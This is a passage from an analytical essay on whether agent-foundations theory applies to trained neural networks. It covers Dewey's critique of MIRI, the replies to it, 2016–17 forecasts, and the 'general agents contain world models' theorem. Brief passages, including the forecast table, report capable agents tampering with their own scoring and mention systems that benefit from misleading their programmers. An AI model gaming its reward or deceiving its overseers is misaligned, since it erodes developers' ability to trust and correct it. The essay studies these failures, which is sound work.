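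| Alignment Project (three described projects) | No | No | No | No |
| RESI (possible first directions) | No | Related: verification and delegation | Related: strategic behaviour | No |
| CoRe Safe AI (stated aims) | No | No | No | No |
| Roth's course | Related: calibration and indistinguishability | No | No | No |
| Fields Academy's course | No | Related: corrigibility, or accepting correction | Related: decision theory | No |

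These descriptions are brief, and researchers may work on problems that their institutions do not list. Conitzer, for instance, directs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon that studies cooperation between AI systems. But universities have generally taken up alignment through subjects they already teach, such as game theory, cryptography and learning theory, and problems outside those subjects are still largely missing.

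### Whether AI-written proofs have increased output

Nobody has published figures showing whether AI-written proofs increased the number of agent foundations papers in 2026. Arb Research's count stops in November 2025, and four papers at a new journal can't show whether there is a trend. RESI plans to use AI agents to test definitions, write and check proofs, and turn theory into experiments, but it has not reported results from this approach. The Alignment Journal allows authors and reviewers to use language models freely.

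Learning theorists like Kosoy might benefit soonest from agents that write proofs, because they can state exactly which bound they want proved. Such agents would help less with a paper like Demski's, where the proofs were easy and the hard part was deciding what counts as a fair problem. If output rises, someone will also have to judge whether the new theorems are worth reading, and the journal's first four papers were still short of six reviewers.

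## Whether the theory applies to trained neural networks

More sympathetic journals would do little for AI safety if theorems about ideal reasoners had no bearing on the networks that companies train. Dewey (2017) gives the most careful argument that they probably have little bearing, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote the essay a few months before Open Philanthropy made its second grant to MIRI.

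He agrees with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should think, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that developers need to be able to describe what an advanced system is doing well enough to justify trusting it. But he doubts that highly reliable agent design will make this possible.

### Dewey's case for irrelevance

MIRI was looking for what Dewey calls a "complete axiomatic" description of reasoning, meaning a set of principles that fully covers some aspect of it and is attractive in its own right. His main objection was that he had found no case in which such a description helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system, or design a system without the fault. The closest precedents were AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI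 inspired their work, but MIRI hoped its research would contribute much more than that.

Even a correct theory of ideal reasoning might not apply to trained neural networks. People can only run an approximation of an ideal reasoner, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. A network that predicts its next input could be described as a rough version of Solomonoff's predictor, but that description might not explain how the network works or when it will fail.

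Dewey also saw a better alternative, mainly from Paul Christiano's writing. Developers could train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. A disastrous decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting. It would not need a perfect grasp of human values, since even a vague one is enough to know that people do not want to be killed. This approach suited the machine learning of the time and did not require researchers to find and solve every important problem about reasoning in advance.

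He thought there was roughly a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced systems. Because few AI researchers advocated the work, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20% if they did little other alignment research. But they would do other research, and he was about 75% confident that it was more promising, so his final estimate was around 10%.

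Dewey did not calculate these figures from a formula. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give 5%, so he evidently left some chance that the theory would help even if the alternative went well. He also thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view a very low probability, such as 1%, because its researchers were thoughtful and had recognised the risks of AI early. Given his 10% estimate, he wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing scale, partly because nobody else was likely to do it.

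### What researchers' lack of interest shows

Dewey expected that if the work were good basic science, a reasonable number of outside AI researchers would recognise it, even if it was not to their taste. He considered whether MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual way of writing had put them off. But the academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 had mostly described them accurately, and some had admired the paper on HOL. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to make a system accept correction, so a general prejudice against MIRI would not explain why they had not taken up this one.

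He then gave a counterexample to his own inference. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a very few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. Yet it had won far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would expect of promising work, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not apply this explanation to the rest of the research because he had no comparable expert testimony in its favour.

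This is consistent, but it means that the lack of supporters matters little once a few well-informed people vouch for the work. Dewey treated it as weak evidence. Going from 25% to 20% changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:4, which is the right adjustment if researchers are three-quarters as likely to ignore a promising programme as an unpromising one. A few months later, the enthusiastic review of logical induction gave Open Philanthropy the kind of testimony Dewey had lacked.

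In *What just happened*, Richard Ngo (2026) criticises Dewey for deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, was dismissive of agent foundations for about five years, and now works on it. His criticism is a fair response to Dewey's argument that the research would attract few newcomers because AI researchers did not support it. It is less fair as a response to Dewey's estimate of whether the theory would apply, which relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who took the risks very seriously.

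### The reply from basic understanding

Soares answered in the comments below the essay, comparing the mistakes he feared to a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that misses the zero can read or write past the end of the text, and attackers still exploit such errors. The decision looked minor, but it became very hard to reverse once other software depended on it.

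He did not expect an advanced system to need flawless code or a proof of safety. He gave two likely ways for a careful project to fail. Its developers might be unable to build a highly capable system at all, or they might easily see that their system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. Soares listed several MIRI expected, such as a system that finds extreme solutions nobody intended, one whose measured goal matches the real goal only while the system is weak, and one that benefits from misleading its programmers. But he did not match each research problem to a failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world must cope with it, and he thought developers who understood such reasoning would be better at handling many kinds of fault. He pointed to Bayesian probability,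 which machine learning researchers use to justify and improve practical methods. He considered AIXI a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already had.

The Bayesian example shows that a theory of ideal reasoning can be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that theories of logical uncertainty or self-trust will be. Christiano's comment suggests a closer connection to trained networks. He expected MIRI's approach to face many of the same obstacles as his own, since a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same way as a learned model. If so, a solution for one might apply to the other, but researchers could also study the problem directly in the learned model.

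### Four claims for the work

Defenders of the theory make different arguments for it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four that people had mixed together, each with different implications for existing systems.

The most modest claim is that the research has some value for safety, whether or not it deserves priority. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This implies only that the theory will occasionally help explain something about real models, as it did with Kimi's drift towards defection.

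MIRI usually argues that the research reduces confusion ("deconfusion"), which does not require a precise theory. On this view, aligning an advanced system without clearer concepts is like aiming a rocket at the Moon without calculus. The argument implies that developers who lack these concepts will misdiagnose their systems' faults, but not which faults, so almost any failure can seem to support it. The critic Rohin Shah objects that an imprecise theory cannot support several further steps of reasoning. Applying this theory to an advanced system takes at least two, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to the advanced system. Ngo argued in 2020 that experimental safety research also reduces confusion.

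A more ambitious aim is a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its makers understand how it reasons. Demski expects this to be possible eventually. Such a theory would imply almost nothing about current models, which developers train instead of specifying step by step. Its success would depend on someone building a different kind of system before trained networks make the effort irrelevant.

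The remaining argument is that a theory could predict roughly how any agent will behave, including a network whose workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation. If $P(x)$ means that people can satisfactorily predict system *x*, building from the ground up requires only

$$\exists x\,P(x), \qquad \text{whereas this argument requires} \qquad \forall x\,P(x).$$

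A builder needs to understand only one advanced system, but a general theory has to cover them all. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who defended this general version, although critics often attacked it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, does pursue it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas behaves without following each molecule. Of the four claims, this one has the clearest consequences for trained networks, so it is the easiest to challenge with experiments.

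### Whether rationality has a simple theory

Critics doubt that such a theory exists. In September 2018, Ngo named the assumption behind it "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, he meant the belief that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, but there is no similar equation for an animal's evolutionary fitness, because the number of descendants it leaves depends on its whole body and surroundings. If intelligence resembles fitness, an elegant theory of ideal agents may be little help in understanding a particular network.

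One reply is that evolution is a useful theory even though nobody can calculate the fitness of a fox. Biologists routinely use mathematical models of populations, and natural selection explains why bodies look designed. A theory of agents that was useful in the same way would be a respectable result, but engineers need much more than that to certify a machine.

In another exchange, a sceptic argued that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and the methods that take about $n^{2.8}$ or even $n^{2.4}$ steps are much more complicated. However, all these methods produce the same result, and its definition fits on one line. A theory of rationality might similarly define what good reasoning achieves without describing how any efficient reasoner does it. Researchers could then state more exactly what they want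 from a network, though they would still have to find out how the network works.

Demski denied that his work depended on this kind of realism. He did not believe in one true rationality or decision theory, but he was still confused about agency, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless until he became less confused. This answers Ngo only if confusion can be reduced without a simple theory, as the deconfusion argument claims.

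Ngo has since changed his mind. In *What just happened*, he points out that physics also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, as did life before Darwin. He is right that people studying a subject can't tell whether it is inherently messy or just not yet understood. But his examples all come from subjects where somebody eventually found a powerful theory, so we can't use them to estimate how often a subject that looks messy has one. He accepts that not all do.

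### The forecasts of 2016 and 2017

Nine years later, some of these judgements can be checked. The table compares what people expected with how things stand in late 2026.

| Expectation in 2016 or 2017 | What happened | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI might resemble the machine learning of the time (Dewey, the advisers) | The most capable systems are deep networks | Critics |
| Learning from human data would work for early advanced systems (Dewey) | Developers train models on human text and feedback, then increasingly on automatically graded tasks | Critics, with a reservation |
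| A project might fail to reach high capability (Soares) | Capabilities kept growing fast | Critics |
| A project might see misalignment but be unable to fix it (Soares) | Developers find and reduce faults, but serious ones persist | MIRI, in part |
| Measured and intended goals would come apart as systems improved (Soares) | Capable agents have tampered with their own scoring | MIRI's diagnosis |
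| Informative failures would appear before systems became too powerful (Dewey) | Many have | Critics, so far |

The first row matters most for Dewey's estimate, because he wrote that much of his hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like existing systems. Suppose, for example, that he thought advanced AI was equally likely to be a new kind of system or a deep network, and gave the theory a 40% chance of applying in the first case and 10% in the second. His overall estimate would then be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. Once it was clear that advanced AI would use deep networks, he should have lowered it to 10%. His actual numbers are unknown, but any that fit his remark would also lead to a lower estimate.

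Dewey wanted people to approve the reasoning itself. He contrasted this with ordinary training, in which a system develops its own way of making decisions while maximising a score. Models now learn much of their reasoning from human writing, but developers also reward them for correct final answers, and nobody approves each step. The success of these models is therefore good evidence that learning from people produces capable systems, but weaker evidence that Dewey's safety argument works.

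Alignment has improved without a theory of ideal agents. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models also tend to be better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that the improvement is too slow to match the higher stakes. This improvement is evidence against the claim that alignment is hopeless without foundations, but since it is too slow, Soares's worry about relying on trial and error could still be justified.

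MIRI was right to expect tampering with scores, but nobody needed its theorems to foresee this, so its correct prediction supports its view of the danger more than its choice of remedy. There also seems to be no clear case since 2017 of what Dewey was looking for, a complete account of ideal reasoning that helped someone repair a capable model.

### A model of the world inside every general agent

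The ICML theorem from Google DeepMind comes closer to predicting something about arbitrary agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a general enough agent must have learned a model of its world, and gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

The environment has a finite number of states, such as a robot's possible positions, and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the bridge and then returning home, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that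 for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent falls short.

For example, suppose a gate opens on 70% of a delivery robot's attempts, and a researcher wants to learn this number from the robot's choices. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it meets if it turns left and then at most *r* of ten attempts succeed, or if it turns right and then more than *r* of ten succeed. The robot cannot influence the gate, so it should pick the more likely option. When *r* is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so the robot turns right. When *r* is 7, the chance of seven or fewer is 62%, so it turns left. The researcher can infer from this switch that the gate opens about seven times in ten. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a full model of the environment.

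An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the gate, an agent that achieves 90% of the best success rate on goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most about 0.07. Goals about a hundred times deeper reduce this bound to 0.007. Even an agent that falls well short of the best success rate must know a lot about its world if its goals are deep enough.

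The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the error bound for the same agent at depth 101 is nearly five times the event's true probability. A very competent agent can therefore contain almost no information about unusual accidents, which seriously limits the recovered model's use for checking safety.

The theorem also excludes agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from its choices.

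They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result does not require agents to be competent at every goal, although a language model deals with far more than 20 states.

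### How much the theorem assumes

The conclusion follows partly from the choice of goals. An agent that can reliably choose between "at most six successes" and "more than six" has in effect answered a question about probability, so its answers unsurprisingly contain probabilities. Real users rarely give an assistant goals like these. Richens and colleagues' proof needs only *n* of these goals. They expect that other sets of tasks would also work, but leave this for future research.

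The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a model of its environment in the sense that its policy holds enough information to reconstruct the environment. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or where in a network the information is stored. Interpretability researchers look for such models in a network's internal activity, whereas the new procedure needs only the agent's behaviour. An outsider could therefore in principle apply it to a network whose weights are secret, but it can miss knowledge that the agent has and does not use.

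*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" succeeds half the time, which is at least half as good as the best choice, but its behaviour reveals nothing. Below the limit, the error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, though the bound is looser than for an agent that never randomises.

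Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose a gate opens 20% of the time, and an optimal robot can choose to aim for either one success or a run of failures. Seven failures in a row have a 21% chance, so the robot chooses them over one success. Eight have only a 17% chance, so it chooses the success. These two choices show that the gate's probability of opening is between about 0.188 and 0.204. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks roughly like (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

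The extension to hidden states is stranger, because the theorem holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. With unlimited time, it can also wander at random until it reaches the right place. It only needs to know which option is likelier. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if delay were penalized. Most practical tasks have deadlines and concern things that somebody can observe, so this part of the result has little bearing on them.

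Richens and colleagues built on reinforcement learning and causal reasoning, and published at ICML. Cifuentes wrote the extension at Dovetail, which aims to make powerful AI safer through foundational mathematics about agents, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*. Unusually, agent foundations researchers are extending a machine learning result, whereas MIRI had hoped that machine learning researchers would eventually take up agent foundations work.

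### Defenders and critics in 2026

Ngo accepts that deep learning succeeded without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. He denies that this settles how to do alignment research, because correctly predicting how people will build AI is no reason to think the same methods will make it safe. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He credits early theorists with the idea that a trained system can have goals different from its training objective. Researchers now use that idea when they study real networks, but it is a concept rather than a theorem, so it supports the case for deconfusion more than the case for a precise theory.

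Some of the strongest doubts about agent foundations come from people who like the work. One commenter on Ngo's essay sees little connection between the field and the alignment of the AI systems now under development, and calls it "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy. The paper on cooperation through Löb's theorem credits this commenter with its main result. Another commenter thinks the field's theorems need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that even studying human intelligence would be more relevant. A third names several kinds of theory that seem to be making progress, including work on how networks learn and on defining agents with causal graphs. Ngo counts the causal work as agent foundations, so how well the field is doing depends partly on which research is counted as part of it.

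Many agent foundations researchers do not expect to settle such questions by experiment. In *Agent foundations*, Altair finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to the work. Defenders often mention Alan Turing, who developed the theory of general-purpose computers before anyone had built one. But engineers then deliberately built the machines Turing's theory described, whereas neural networks already exist and nobody designed them to satisfy the axioms of a theory of agency.

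Readers of Ngo's essay argued over a different precedent, the steam engine. One said that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, so engineering often has to come first. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. Both agreed that engineering and theory had helped each other. Black learned about heat by measuring real substances, so his example supports theorists who test their ideas on trained networks more than those who study only ideal agents.
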